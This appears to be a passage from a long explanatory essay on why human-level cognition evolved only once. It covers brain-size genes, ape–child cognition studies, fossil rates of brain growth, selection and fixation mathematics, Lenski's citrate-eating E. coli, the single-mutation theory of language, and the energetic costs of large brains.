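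NOTCH2NL, a group of nearly identical genes, delays the point at which progenitor cells turn into neurons. A progenitor can then divide more times first and so produce more neurons. Fiddes, Lodewijk and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Specific NOTCH2NL Genes Affect Notch Signaling and Cortical Neurogenesis*, grew small balls of human brain tissue from stem cells. When they deleted the genes, the progenitors turned into neurons too soon. People who lack the stretch of chromosome 1 containing these genes often have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones, though other genes in the stretch could contribute.

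These experiments measured cells and tissue, so they do not show how much either gene adds to thinking. They suggest that mutations that enlarge the cortex need not be extraordinary. Such a mutation might still not spread, because a larger cortex needs more energy.

### Apes and two-year-olds compared

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. They wanted to find out which abilities separate humans from other apes before schooling has much effect. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing suitable tools. The social tasks involved following someone's gaze, understanding pointing and copying a demonstrated solution.

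| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children outperformed the chimpanzees only on the social tasks, and by far the most on copying a solution. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, which then help them master everything else.

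De Waal, Boesch and colleagues objected in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008) that the children and apes were tested under unequal conditions. A human tested every participant, so only the children were tested by their own species. The children also had a parent nearby, while the apes worked through a barrier. Apes could find it harder to read a human's gaze or copy a human's actions than to do the same with another ape. General unease with the testers would not explain the results, since the chimpanzees did well on the physical tasks with the same people.

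The children had also spent two and a half years among people who talked to them, pointed things out and showed them how things work, so some of their lead could come from upbringing rather than inheritance. The similar scores on the physical tasks don't show that the two species reason equally well, because the children had years of development ahead and many of the chimpanzees were adults. The study's best-supported finding is that the human advantage in social learning appears early, before any comparable advantage in dealing with objects.

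### How fast brains grew

Fossils can show whether the enlarged brain appeared suddenly, as a single lucky mutation might suggest, because a skull preserves the volume of the brain it held, though it cannot show thoughts. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) gathered measurements from 285 hominins, the group made up of humans and all the extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees.

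Püschel and colleagues found that hominin brains grew gradually within species, rather than jumping in relative size when new species formed. Their statistical analysis allowed for body size and for how closely the species were related. Later members of a species had larger brains than earlier ones, while differences in brain size between species followed body size. Brains grew slowly in early hominins such as *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

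Body weight is a weak point in the data, because 184 of the 285 individuals had no estimate. For each of these, the team drew a weight at random from the range known for the species, and they repeated this 1,000 times. The results also held when they filled the gaps or assigned fossils to species in other ways. Random weights would still tend to hide any real link between brain and body size within a species, although that link is weak in living primates too.

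Other researchers think brain size rose less steadily. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped fossils into 100,000-year periods, regardless of species. He found little change from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, another pause until 700,000 years ago, and growth again until about 10,000 years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* likewise argues that long periods without change do not fit a smooth trend within species.

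These disagreements are about pauses in a process that took hundreds of thousands of years even in its fast phases. Gingerich calculated that the typical change from one generation to the next was almost the same as the change biologists measure in living populations, so the fossils can be explained without an unusual kind of evolution.

Not every hominin species followed the trend towards larger brains, and some evidently survived for a long time without one. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about one metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres and made sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, in southern Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres when Neanderthals were already alive.

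### Technology came late

Technology has a very different history. *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya* (Harmand, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) describes the oldest known stone tools, which hominins made before the brain had grown much. Stone handaxes appeared about 1.7 million years ago and kept broadly similar forms for more than a million years. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and the first radio telescopes date from the 1930s.

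This last burst seems to have come mainly from accumulated knowledge, because humans went from stone tools to radio telescopes without any further increase in brain size. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the average *Homo sapiens* brain reached 1,499 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age, before farming, and has shrunk since.

### Neanderthals, Denisovans and the word "once"

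Other hominins besides *Homo sapiens* had large brains. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. For years, their relatives in Asia, the Denisovans, were known almost entirely from DNA and a few fragments of bone and teeth. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2025) then recovered Denisovan DNA from a skull found near Harbin, in China, that once held a brain of about 1,420 cubic centimetres. Neanderthals and Denisovans also carried NOTCH2NL and ARHGAP11B.

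Prüfer, Racimo and colleagues estimated in *The complete genome sequence of a Neanderthal from the Altai Mountains* (2014) that the ancestors of modern humans separated from those of Neanderthals and Denisovans between 550,000 and 765,000 years ago. Brains kept growing after the split. If Püschel and colleagues are right about growth within species, Neanderthals and our own ancestors enlarged their brains separately, starting from a shared size already well above an ape's. This repeated improvement would count as a second origin of human-level cognition only if both lineages reached that level after the split.

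The separation was also incomplete. In *A Draft Sequence of the Neandertal Genome*, Green, Krause and colleagues (2010) estimated that 1% to 4% of the DNA of people outside Africa came from Neanderthals. Slon, Mafessoni and colleagues (2018) identified a girl with a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father from a bone fragment. Because the groups exchanged genes, a useful mutation in one could have reached the others. Children of mixed couples also grew up and had children, which suggests that the groups could live together at least some of the time, though it is weak evidence about whether their minds were equal.

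Even if Neanderthals reached human-level cognition independently, that would be only slight evidence that it evolves easily. Lineweaver's measure of independence, the share of life's history that lineages have spent apart, was about 12% for eyes but is less than 0.02% for Neanderthals and modern humans. If two such close relatives both evolved human-level cognition, that would show that the last steps were easy for a large-brained, tool-making hominin, but not how rarely such a hominin evolves.

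Mills and colleagues also suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, and that our species may then have driven the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether modern humans caused the Neanderthals' disappearance. Since these relatives interbred, the claim that human-level cognition evolved only once makes most sense when applied to the whole group.

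### Degree or kind

Charles Darwin thought that the mental difference between humans and other animals was one of degree. Mills and colleagues tend to agree, and cite a comparison of many species that found no higher human ability "without any precursors". On this view, humans have the same kinds of mental abilities as crows, apes and octopuses, but to an unusual degree.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) reject this in *Darwin's mistake*. They accept that animals perceive relations, such as one stick being longer than another, but argue that only humans can reason about relations separately from the things they relate. For example, a person can see that a pond is to a lake as a village is to a city, although ponds and villages look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues trace many human abilities to this capacity, including language, causal explanation and understanding what others believe.

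In a simple test of the claim, an animal sees two identical shapes and must then choose between a new pair that match each other and a pair that do not. The correct choice depends only on the relation between the shapes. Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, report that two hooded crows passed this test after training only on matching individual items. Penn and colleagues had already questioned such tests, because an animal might just notice that one display looks more varied than the other. The result narrows the proposed gap but does not close it, since no crow has been shown to use analogies across unrelated subjects as people do.

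Barton and Barrett think the comparison starts from a mistake. Researchers choose abilities that matter to humans, look for them in other species, and call the matches convergent intelligence. People sometimes describe crows as "feathered apes", for example, which judges them by their resemblance to primates. Barton and Barrett argue that whatever makes humans unusual is unlikely to be the same thing that varies among other animals. If they are right, a crow that builds a four-piece tool may be no closer to a human mind than a bird that doesn't use tools. Their argument doesn't change what von Bayern's birds did, but it weakens any attempt to count clever species as having almost evolved human-level cognition.

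The physical evidence favours a difference of degree between apes and humans. The human brain is an enlarged primate brain, and it grew over hundreds of thousands of generations. Such gradual change can still have an abrupt effect on how knowledge accumulates. If each generation loses more of what it is taught than it adds, knowledge dwindles, and a slight improvement in learning may be enough to make it grow instead.

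## How natural selection spreads an advantage

Every inherited difference between a human brain and an ape's began as a mutation in one individual and then had to spread through the species. Whether a mutation spreads, and how quickly, depends mainly on its selection coefficient, *s*, the proportional gain in fitness it gives its carriers. If 100 ordinary individuals leave 200 surviving offspring and 100 carriers leave 202, *s* is 0.01. A mutation reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it.

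### From one carrier to everyone

Roberts and Josephs (2026) recount in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks* that many naturalists in the early twentieth century doubted that selection worked fast enough to matter. The geneticists Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright used mathematical models to show that it did. They also showed that most useful mutations disappear.

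A new mutation can easily be lost because only one copy exists. Its carrier may die young, or may pass on the other copy of the gene to every child. The UBC lecture *Probabilistic Model* sets out Haldane's 1927 assumptions. In a population of constant size, each gene copy leaves one copy in the next generation on average, with random variation around that number. A copy with an advantage leaves 1 + *s* on average. The chance that it leaves none is e^(−(1 + *s*)), which is about 37% when *s* is small. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* gives the same figure for the risk of loss in the first generation alone.

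To find the chance of lasting survival, call it *P*. Each copy in the next generation starts a line of its own, which also survives with probability *P*. The mutation dies out only if none of these lines survives, so

1 − *P* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*P*)

When *s* is small, the solution is close to *P* = 2*s*. A mutation with *s* = 0.01 therefore dies out about 98 times in 100, even though it is useful every time. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations that tested this, with 200,000 trials for each value of *s* in a population of 250,000. The results were close to 2*s* for small advantages and fell below it for large ones.

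The approximation also depends on how evenly reproduction is spread across a species. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general version, in which a useful mutation's chance of surviving is 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring. If a few parents produce most of the next generation, luck matters more and fewer useful mutations survive.

Once a mutation is common enough that chance is unlikely to eliminate it, its spread is much more predictable. The ratio of mutant to ordinary copies grows by a factor of about 1 + *s* in each generation. Since each person has two copies of most genes, a population of *N* people has 2*N* copies. The ratio starts near 1 to 2*N* and ends near 2*N* to 1, which takes about (2/*s*) ln(2*N*) generations. With *s* = 0.01 and *N* = 10,000, the mutation makes up less than 1% of copies after 500 generations, passes 50% at about generation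 1,000, and exceeds 99% by generation 1,500.

| In a population of 10,000 | No advantage | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching fixation | 1 in 20,000 | about 2% | about 18% |
| Generations to fixation | about 40,000 | about 2,000 | about 200 |
| Years, at 25 to 30 per generation | 1 million or more | 50,000 to 60,000 | 5,000 to 6,000 |

*Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (Stephan, 2025) gives 198.1 generations for the case in the last column. *Sweeps in time* uses another common formula, 2 ln(2*Ns*)/*s*, which gives about 1,060 generations for *s* = 0.01 and 150 for *s* = 0.1. These times are shorter because a mutation that survives its risky first generations has usually spread faster than average during them. With either formula, population size matters much less than *s*. For both advantages in the table, a population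 of a million would take less than twice as long as one of 10,000.

Even the slower figure is short by evolutionary standards, but waiting for the mutation can take far longer. Suppose a mutation arises once in every 100 million gene copies, a plausible rate for a change to one letter of human DNA. In a population of 10,000, it would appear about once in 5,000 generations. If *s* is 0.01, it would have to appear about 50 times before one copy survived, so the average wait would be 250,000 generations, or about six million years. That is roughly the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The wait is much shorter if many mutations would have a similar effect. A larger advantage also shortens it, because more of the new copies survive, but does not make the mutation appear more often.

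### The species boundary

These formulas describe a single interbreeding population. A human mutation cannot spread to chimpanzees, even if it doubles the number of surviving human offspring. For chimpanzees to gain the same ability, a suitable mutation would have to appear in a chimpanzee and survive the same early risks.

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that genes can move between related species through interbreeding, and that microbes can pass genes to quite different lineages. Neanderthals and modern humans exchanged genes by interbreeding. But crows, octopuses and elephants could not acquire human genes in either way, and neither could chimpanzees by the time the hominin brain began its main growth.

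A trait can end up in many species if the species that has it splits into more, as happened repeatedly with eyes. The hominin line also branched, but only one of its species is alive today. That species' success may have changed the world for other animals, but they did not inherit the mutations that led to it.

### Why a better mind may leave no more children

The selection coefficient, *s*, measures only how a mutation affects the number of surviving offspring. Half a million years ago, a hominin might have had a mutation that would have let her learn algebra, which did not yet exist. If the mutation made no difference to how many of her children survived, *s* was zero, and the mutation had the same 1 in 20,000 chance of fixation as one with no effect.

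Natural selection favors a smarter animal only if it turns its ability into food, safety, mates or better care for its young, and the gain exceeds any disadvantage, such as the energy that extra brain tissue uses. Sagan's maxim that it is better to be smart than stupid leaves out these conditions. If a mutation raises the number of surviving offspring by 2% through better foraging and lowers it by 3% through hunger, the selection coefficient *s* is about −0.01. Selection then works against the mutation even though its carriers solve problems better.

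Selection cannot favor a mutation for what descendants will later build on it. Farming and medicine eventually multiplied human numbers, but they came too late to help an ancestral mutation through its first generations, when most losses occur. Before farming, there was also a limit to how many children anyone could raise, so de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, consider no advantage above *s* = 1, which means twice the usual number of offspring. Even a mutation that would eventually make advanced technology possible had to spread on advantages of this size or, far more likely, much smaller ones.

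Whether a mutation spreads also depends on who benefits from it. Suppose a mutation helps one woman invent a better way to dig up roots, and everyone in her band copies it. If the whole band then raises 5% more children, the mutation's carriers have no reproductive advantage over their neighbours. Some of those neighbours may be relatives who carry the same mutation, so helping them can favour its spread. But selection acts mostly on differences between individuals, and an invention that everyone can copy tends to remove those differences.

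Selection can still produce complicated traits. An early form of a trait can spread for a reason unrelated to its later use, as opsins did before there were eyes. A mind capable of mathematics could have evolved in the same way if each stage helped its owner find food or deal with other people. What is helpful can also change along the way, and people cite this when arguing about whether AI will develop as human intelligence did.

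### Fitness valleys

A fitness valley is a series of intermediate forms that are less fit than the starting form but lead to a fitter one. Even a shallow valley can have an enormous effect on evolution.

In a hypothetical population of 10,000, two mutations, A and B, together raise fitness from 1.00 to 1.05, and A has to come first. As before, each arises once in every 100 million gene copies, or about once in 5,000 generations. The two cases below differ only in the effect of A by itself.

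- If A alone gives a fitness of 1.02, about 4% of new copies survive, and one that reaches fixation arises about every 125,000 generations. B then adds about 3%, and a successful copy takes another 85,000 generations or so to arise. The total is roughly 210,000 generations.
- If A alone gives a fitness of 0.98, it has practically no chance of fixation. Each new line of A shrinks by 2% per generation on average, and adds up to only about 50 copies over its whole existence. B has to arise in one of those, at odds of about 1 in 2 million, and a new double mutant then has about a 1 in 10 chance of surviving. A would have to appear about 20 million times, which takes 100 billion generations.

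Both routes lead to an equally large advantage, but the second takes almost half a million times as long. A larger advantage would hardly help, because even if every double mutant survived, the wait would still be about 10 billion generations.

Biologists often picture such problems as an adaptive landscape, a map on which height represents fitness. Selection tends to push a population uphill, so a population on a low peak can stay there even when a higher one is nearby. But Blount and colleagues warn in their review that this picture has limits. Real genomes can vary in so many ways that nobody can map every path, and a route that looks blocked may have a way around. A change in the environment can also turn a valley between peaks into an uphill slope. Large populations are also more likely to cross a valley, because they produce more double mutants.

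The evolution of eyes largely avoided this difficulty, at least in Nilsson and Pelger's model, where every step was an improvement. Nobody has mapped the steps between an ape's mind and a human one in comparable detail, and we do not know whether that route contained a fitness valley. We can best see the effects of a valley in organisms that breed fast enough for us to watch them evolve.

### The bacteria that began to eat citrate

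In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. His laboratory moves them to fresh medium every day. The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. A 1950 recipe included citrate because it helped penicillin kill unwanted cells in one kind of experiment, and later laboratories kept it.

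Any cell that could eat citrate would therefore have a large, unused food supply. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that each population produced billions of mutations over more than 30,000 generations without evolving this ability. After about 31,500 generations, or some 15 years, cells in one population began to use citrate weakly. By about generation 33,000, descendants that used it well made up most of the population, which had grown several-fold. The other eleven populations lived in separate flasks, so they could not inherit the mutation, and none had evolved the ability by generation 65,000.

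*E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was switched off when oxygen was present. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) traced the change to a duplication that placed a copy of this gene beside a stretch of DNA that is active when oxygen is present. The first bacteria to use citrate did so poorly, because the protein exports another nutrient, such as succinate, for every citrate it imports. The bacteria could use all the citrate each day only after another mutation switched on a second transporter, which recovers the succinate.

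The delay may have occurred because the duplication was extremely rare, or because it depended on mutations earlier in the population's history. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, tried to distinguish between these explanations by restarting evolution from stored cells of different ages. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations produced citrate users significantly more often, though still rarely. He concluded that earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

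In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) tested how the duplication would have affected fitness at different stages of the experiment. They inserted an imitation of it into bacteria from those stages and let the altered cells compete with otherwise identical ones. The change raised fitness by about 2% in the strain that went on to evolve citrate use and by about 1% in the original ancestor, although a 1% gain is close to the limit of what the method can detect.

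The change was harmful, however, in 11 of 23 strains from the intervening generations, and in five of them it reduced fitness by more than 20%. In these strains, a change that had probably once been slightly beneficial had become harmful. In two of the worst-affected strains, the altered bacteria took much longer to start growing after each transfer. They reached a higher density than their rivals when grown alone, but their late start put them at a disadvantage in a shared flask, so selection acted against a change that would have made the whole population larger.

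Competition probably kept the ancestor from taking the early opportunity. Other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more than 1%, and their carriers crowded out any cell with a slight ability to use citrate. Some of these mutations then made citrate use harmful, a kind of path that Leon and colleagues call "short-sighted". Citrate users did not last long enough to improve until further mutations had removed the harm and large gains on glucose had become rarer. A later paper from the same experiment, *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, attributes the removal of the harm to an earlier adaptation for feeding on acetate, a waste product of other cells.

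### How rare was the citrate mutation?

Other microbiologists doubt that citrate use needed a special history. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) describes experiments in which *E. coli* had only citrate to eat, and citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations. Citrate users also appeared within two weeks when the researchers followed Lenski's method but transferred the bacteria every week instead of every day. The longer interval gave cells with extra copies of the citrate gene more time to benefit after the glucose ran out. With daily transfers, selection favoured those cells for only part of each cycle, and cells easily lose extra gene copies.

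Minnich and Hovde also used a different strain, K12, which can recover succinate without a new mutation. Lenski's strain, B, has a broken control gene and needed the extra change. Minnich and Hovde think that all twelve populations would soon have evolved citrate use if Lenski had started with K12. They put the chance of strain B getting both changes at about 1 in 100 trillion. They note that roughly 100 trillion cells had lived by the time full citrate use appeared, so by their estimate the odds alone would explain the delay.

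Their estimate is rough because one of its two factors is uncertain by at least tenfold. If it is about right, Blount's failure to find citrate users among some 17 trillion early cells is unsurprising and provides little evidence about the role of history. But the estimate uses the same odds of evolving citrate use for early and late cells, so it does not explain why later samples evolved it more often. It also leaves out the harm that Leon and colleagues measured in the intermediate strains. The evidence favours a role for history under Lenski's conditions, while the K12 results show that the same ability can evolve quickly from a slightly different starting point.

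The rate at which citrate use evolved depended on one broken gene and on how often someone changed the medium, so the original result of one success in twelve populations is not a general measure of how hard citrate use is to evolve. The single origin of human-level cognition could be equally sensitive to its starting point, but nobody can test this by rerunning evolution with another ape.

### Did language come from a single mutation?

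The same mathematics bears on a well-known claim by Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Why Only Us* (2016), they argue that language rests on a single mental operation called Merge. Merge combines two items, such as "red" and "boat", into a unit that can itself be combined with others, as in "the red boat" and "she sold the red boat". Because Merge can be repeated without limit, a finite vocabulary yields an unlimited number of sentences.

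Berwick and Chomsky hold that only modern humans have Merge, and that it came from one mutation. They see a sudden burst of symbolic behaviour between the appearance of modern human anatomy and our species' spread out of Africa, which they think left too little time for a series of mutations. They also think Merge first helped people think rather than talk. *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, an article they wrote with colleagues, also argues that language is not the same as communication. The distinction matters to their case because a mutation useful only for conversation would have done little for its first carrier, who had nobody to converse with.

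De Boer and colleagues accepted all these assumptions for the sake of argument and asked whether one large mutation was more likely than several smaller ones. They used a window of about 100,000 years and an effective population of at most 15,000. The effective population is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would evolve in the same way, and it is usually smaller than the number of people alive.

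They found that the single mutation's advantage was so large that it would have had a good chance of survival and would have reached everyone in time. The time limit does not rule out mutations with smaller advantages either. The window is about 3,300 to 4,000 generations long, and a mutation with *s* = 0.01 needs about 2,000 to spread. Several can spread at once, so their times do not have to be added together. If one dies out, another with a similar effect may arise later.

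The difference lies in how often mutations of each size arise. Theory suggests that small benefits are common and that larger ones are exponentially rarer. De Boer and colleagues estimated how much rarer using measurements from a virus, because comparable data for humans do not exist. They set the average benefit at 1/30, slightly higher than the virus data implied, to avoid a bias against mutations with large benefits. On this assumption, about 1 useful mutation in 20 has an *s* of at least 0.1, but only about 1 in 10 trillion has an *s* of at least 1. A mutation of that size is more than ten times as likely to survive as an average one, but this is far too small an advantage to make up for its rarity.

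Finally, they simulated the process by adding up random successful mutations until the total gain in fitness reached 1. No single mutation could realistically provide the whole gain. Nearly every run included at least one fairly large step, with an *s* between 0.1 and 0.4, and the number of steps was moderate, at about 15 by a rough calculation from their figures. Large mutations are rarer than small ones but more likely to survive, so the most likely history falls between one very large change and thousands of tiny ones.

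The exact numbers are unreliable because a virus is a poor guide to human mutations and the simulation assumes that each mutation adds its benefit independently. But even if the average benefit were three times larger, at 1/10, mutations with an *s* of at least 1 would still be rare. They would make up about 1 in 22,000 useful mutations, rather than the estimated 1 in 10 trillion.

A defender of the single mutation can reply that small steps were not available. Berwick and Chomsky describe Merge as indivisible, so a creature either has it or lacks it. If half of Merge is impossible or useless, selection cannot build it gradually, and the rarity of a large mutation would help explain why language evolved only once. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, call this reasoning the "no half-Merge fallacy". An ability can be described as all-or-nothing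 and still depend on parts that develop by degrees. For example, a person either can or cannot juggle three balls, but the timing and coordination it requires vary continuously and are useful for other things.

Martins and Boeckx also doubt the sudden burst that the timing argument relies on, because recent evidence points to several populations and many stages in the evolution of *Homo sapiens*. De Boer and colleagues add that all living humans share very few mutations that our extinct relatives lacked, and that none of those is known to be specific to language. A decisive mutation for Merge is still possible, but the case for it rests on linguistic theory, without independent support from the speed of evolution.

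## What a larger brain costs

A larger brain has disadvantages besides the energy it uses. The body grows slowly while the brain develops, a large head makes birth dangerous, and a young animal has to live long enough to benefit from what it learns.

### Energy, growth, birth and time

According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the brain uses 3–4% of the body's energy at rest in most mammals, about 8% in monkeys and apes, and 20–25% in adult humans, whose brains make up only 2% of their weight. *From fossils to mind* reports that the human cortex contains roughly a fifth of the brain's neurons but uses nearly 60% of its energy, while the cerebellum contains about four-fifths and uses about 10%. If the same is true of elephants, their neurons use less energy than their total number suggests, because nearly all of them are in the cerebellum.

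The brain takes a much larger share of the body's energy in childhood. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) used existing brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain consumes from birth to adulthood. At its childhood peak, the brain uses glucose at a rate equal to 66% of resting metabolism, or 43% of all the energy the body needs in a day. PsyPost reports that glucose use in these data was highest at age five, although earlier researchers had thought the burden was greatest at birth.

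Children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains need the most fuel. Kuzawa and colleagues found that, until puberty, weight gain slowed as the brain's demand rose and sped up as it fell. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if brain and body compete for the same fuel. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that other apes do not give brain growth this priority, and that the human pattern keeps children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer.

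A larger brain also makes birth more dangerous. A human baby's head fits tightly through its mother's pelvis, and if labour stalls where no surgeon is available, both may die. Human brains do much of their growing after birth, which makes delivery easier but leaves the infant helpless, so somebody has to carry and feed it.

Finally, the benefits of learning come late. Suppose 3% of young hominins die each year, and a mutation that improves learning also delays the first birth by five years. Only about 86% of carriers survive the delay (0.97 to the power 5), so the survivors must raise about 16% more offspring than their rivals to make up for the deaths. If 10% die each year, they must raise 69% more. Delaying reproduction to learn is therefore a poor strategy for a mouse, which is likely to die young however clever it is.

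### When the next gram pays

These costs limit how large a brain can profitably become. Selection enlarges a brain only while the next gram adds more offspring than it takes away, however useful the brain is as a whole. To illustrate this, let *x* be brain size and suppose that the brain's contribution to fitness is

*W* = *b* ln(*x*) − *cx*

Here *b* measures how useful brain tissue is, and *c* is how much each unit of it reduces fitness. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, because each doubling of the brain adds the same benefit. One more unit adds *b*/*x* to fitness and subtracts *c*, so fitness is highest when the two are equal, at *x* = *b*/*c*.

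With *b* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.002, for example, the best size is 450 cubic centimetres, about the size of an *Australopithecus* brain. At 900, another cubic centimetre would add 0.001 and subtract 0.002, so selection would favour a smaller brain. The best size would triple to 1,350 if *b* tripled, if *c* fell to a third, or if both changed in combination, such as *b* doubling and *c* falling by a third.

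The numbers are invented, and how large a change is needed depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the benefit is instead *b*√*x*, which levels off more slowly, the best size is (*b*/2*c*)², and *b* has to rise only by a factor of about 1.7 to triple the brain's size.

### Guppies, flies and wasps

One way to measure the costs is to breed animals for larger brains and see what else changes. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues did this with guppies. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how they began with three groups of 75 breeding pairs. Weighing a brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods before measuring the parents' brains relative to body length. In each group, they founded one line with offspring from the quarter of pairs with the largest brains and another with offspring from the quarter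 with the smallest.

After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9% larger than in the small-brained lines. Scientific American reports that large-brained females did much better on a learning task based on numbers, but males showed no benefit. Guts were 20% smaller in large-brained males and 8% smaller in large-brained females. The large-brained fish also produced 19% fewer offspring.

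The gain in ability is less certain than the losses. Healy and Rowe disputed that the number task showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their own interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Later tests gave mixed results. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males were faster to learn the route through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found no such advantage among 96 females in a task where the rewarded choice kept switching, although by the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4% in brain size and 11.9% in neuron number.

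The fish lived in tanks with regular meals, where a larger brain had little chance to benefit them, so wild guppies might lose less than 19%. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* takes the rapid response in all three groups as a sign that the necessary genetic variation already existed. If guppies could have evolved larger brains within a few generations, they most likely had not because the disadvantages outweighed the benefits.

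Wild rodents may show the same balance. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis* (title shortened) compared rodents at different elevations and found smaller brains in mountain populations of two genera than in their lowland relatives. Oxygen and fuel are harder to supply at high altitude, so each gram of brain should be harder to sustain there.

Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, studied learning rather than brain size. Fruit fly populations bred to remember which of two foods had earlier tasted bitter evolved better learning, but their larvae became worse at competing with other larvae. Learning ability also trades off against lifespan. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that long-lived flies were almost 40% worse at learning when young, though the difference disappeared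 with age. This trade-off is a problem for any lineage that needs a long life to benefit from learning.

Better learning seems to do much less harm in other insects. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps bred for fast learning with ordinary wasps and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves or number of eggs. The wasps' learning ability gradually declined after the selective breeding stopped, which suggests that fast learning has a small disadvantage that the other measurements did not detect.

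### Where the energy came from

Humans and chimpanzees use similar amounts of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight, according to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*. So if the human brain takes a larger share of that energy, some other part of the body must take less. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that this part was the gut. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* summarises their argument that a better diet let our ancestors manage with a smaller gut, and that the energy this saved went to the brain.

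The guppies fit this hypothesis, but mammals in general do not. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* describes a 2011 study in which Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After adjusting for fat-free body mass, they found that species with larger brains did not have a smaller gut, or less of any other organ that uses a lot of energy, though they tended to carry less fat. Aiello herself was wary of extending the guppy result to other animals in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*. The mammal data count against a general trade-off between brain and gut, but our ancestors might still have made that trade-off, because a single lineage can differ from the average of a hundred species.

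Cooking is another candidate, because it makes food easier to digest, so the same meal yields more energy. But cooking would have had to start very early to explain the growth that Gingerich dates to between 2 and 1.5 million years ago. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* rejects any link.

Others, such as grandmothers and older siblings, could also have helped feed a child, so that the mother did not have to supply all the energy for the child's brain. González-Forero and Gardner (2018) note in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* that mammals whose young receive care from animals other than the mother tend to have larger brains.

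Humans may also obtain and burn more energy overall. Humans and chimpanzees have similar resting metabolic rates, which is evidence against the idea that humans burn more energy at rest, but these rates don't include the energy people use while active.

All these proposals concern the cost, *c*. Under the logarithmic formula, even if the changes they describe halved *c*, the benefit would still have to rise by 50% for the best brain size to triple.

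### What made a larger brain worth having

According to the long-standing social brain hypothesis, larger brains were beneficial because they helped individuals outwit one another or form alliances, so every improvement in one mind made improvements in others more valuable. According to ecological explanations, larger brains instead helped individuals find and process food.

Comparisons between species mostly favour ecological over social explanations of brain size. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara, 2021) found that diet was consistently related to brain size in primates, with some evidence for social life as well. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) found strong effects of foraging and of how chicks develop in 1,886 bird species, while the social effects were the opposite of what the social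 brain hypothesis predicts. But *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) warns that such correlations cannot establish causation. Large groups might favour large brains, or large brains might make large groups possible.

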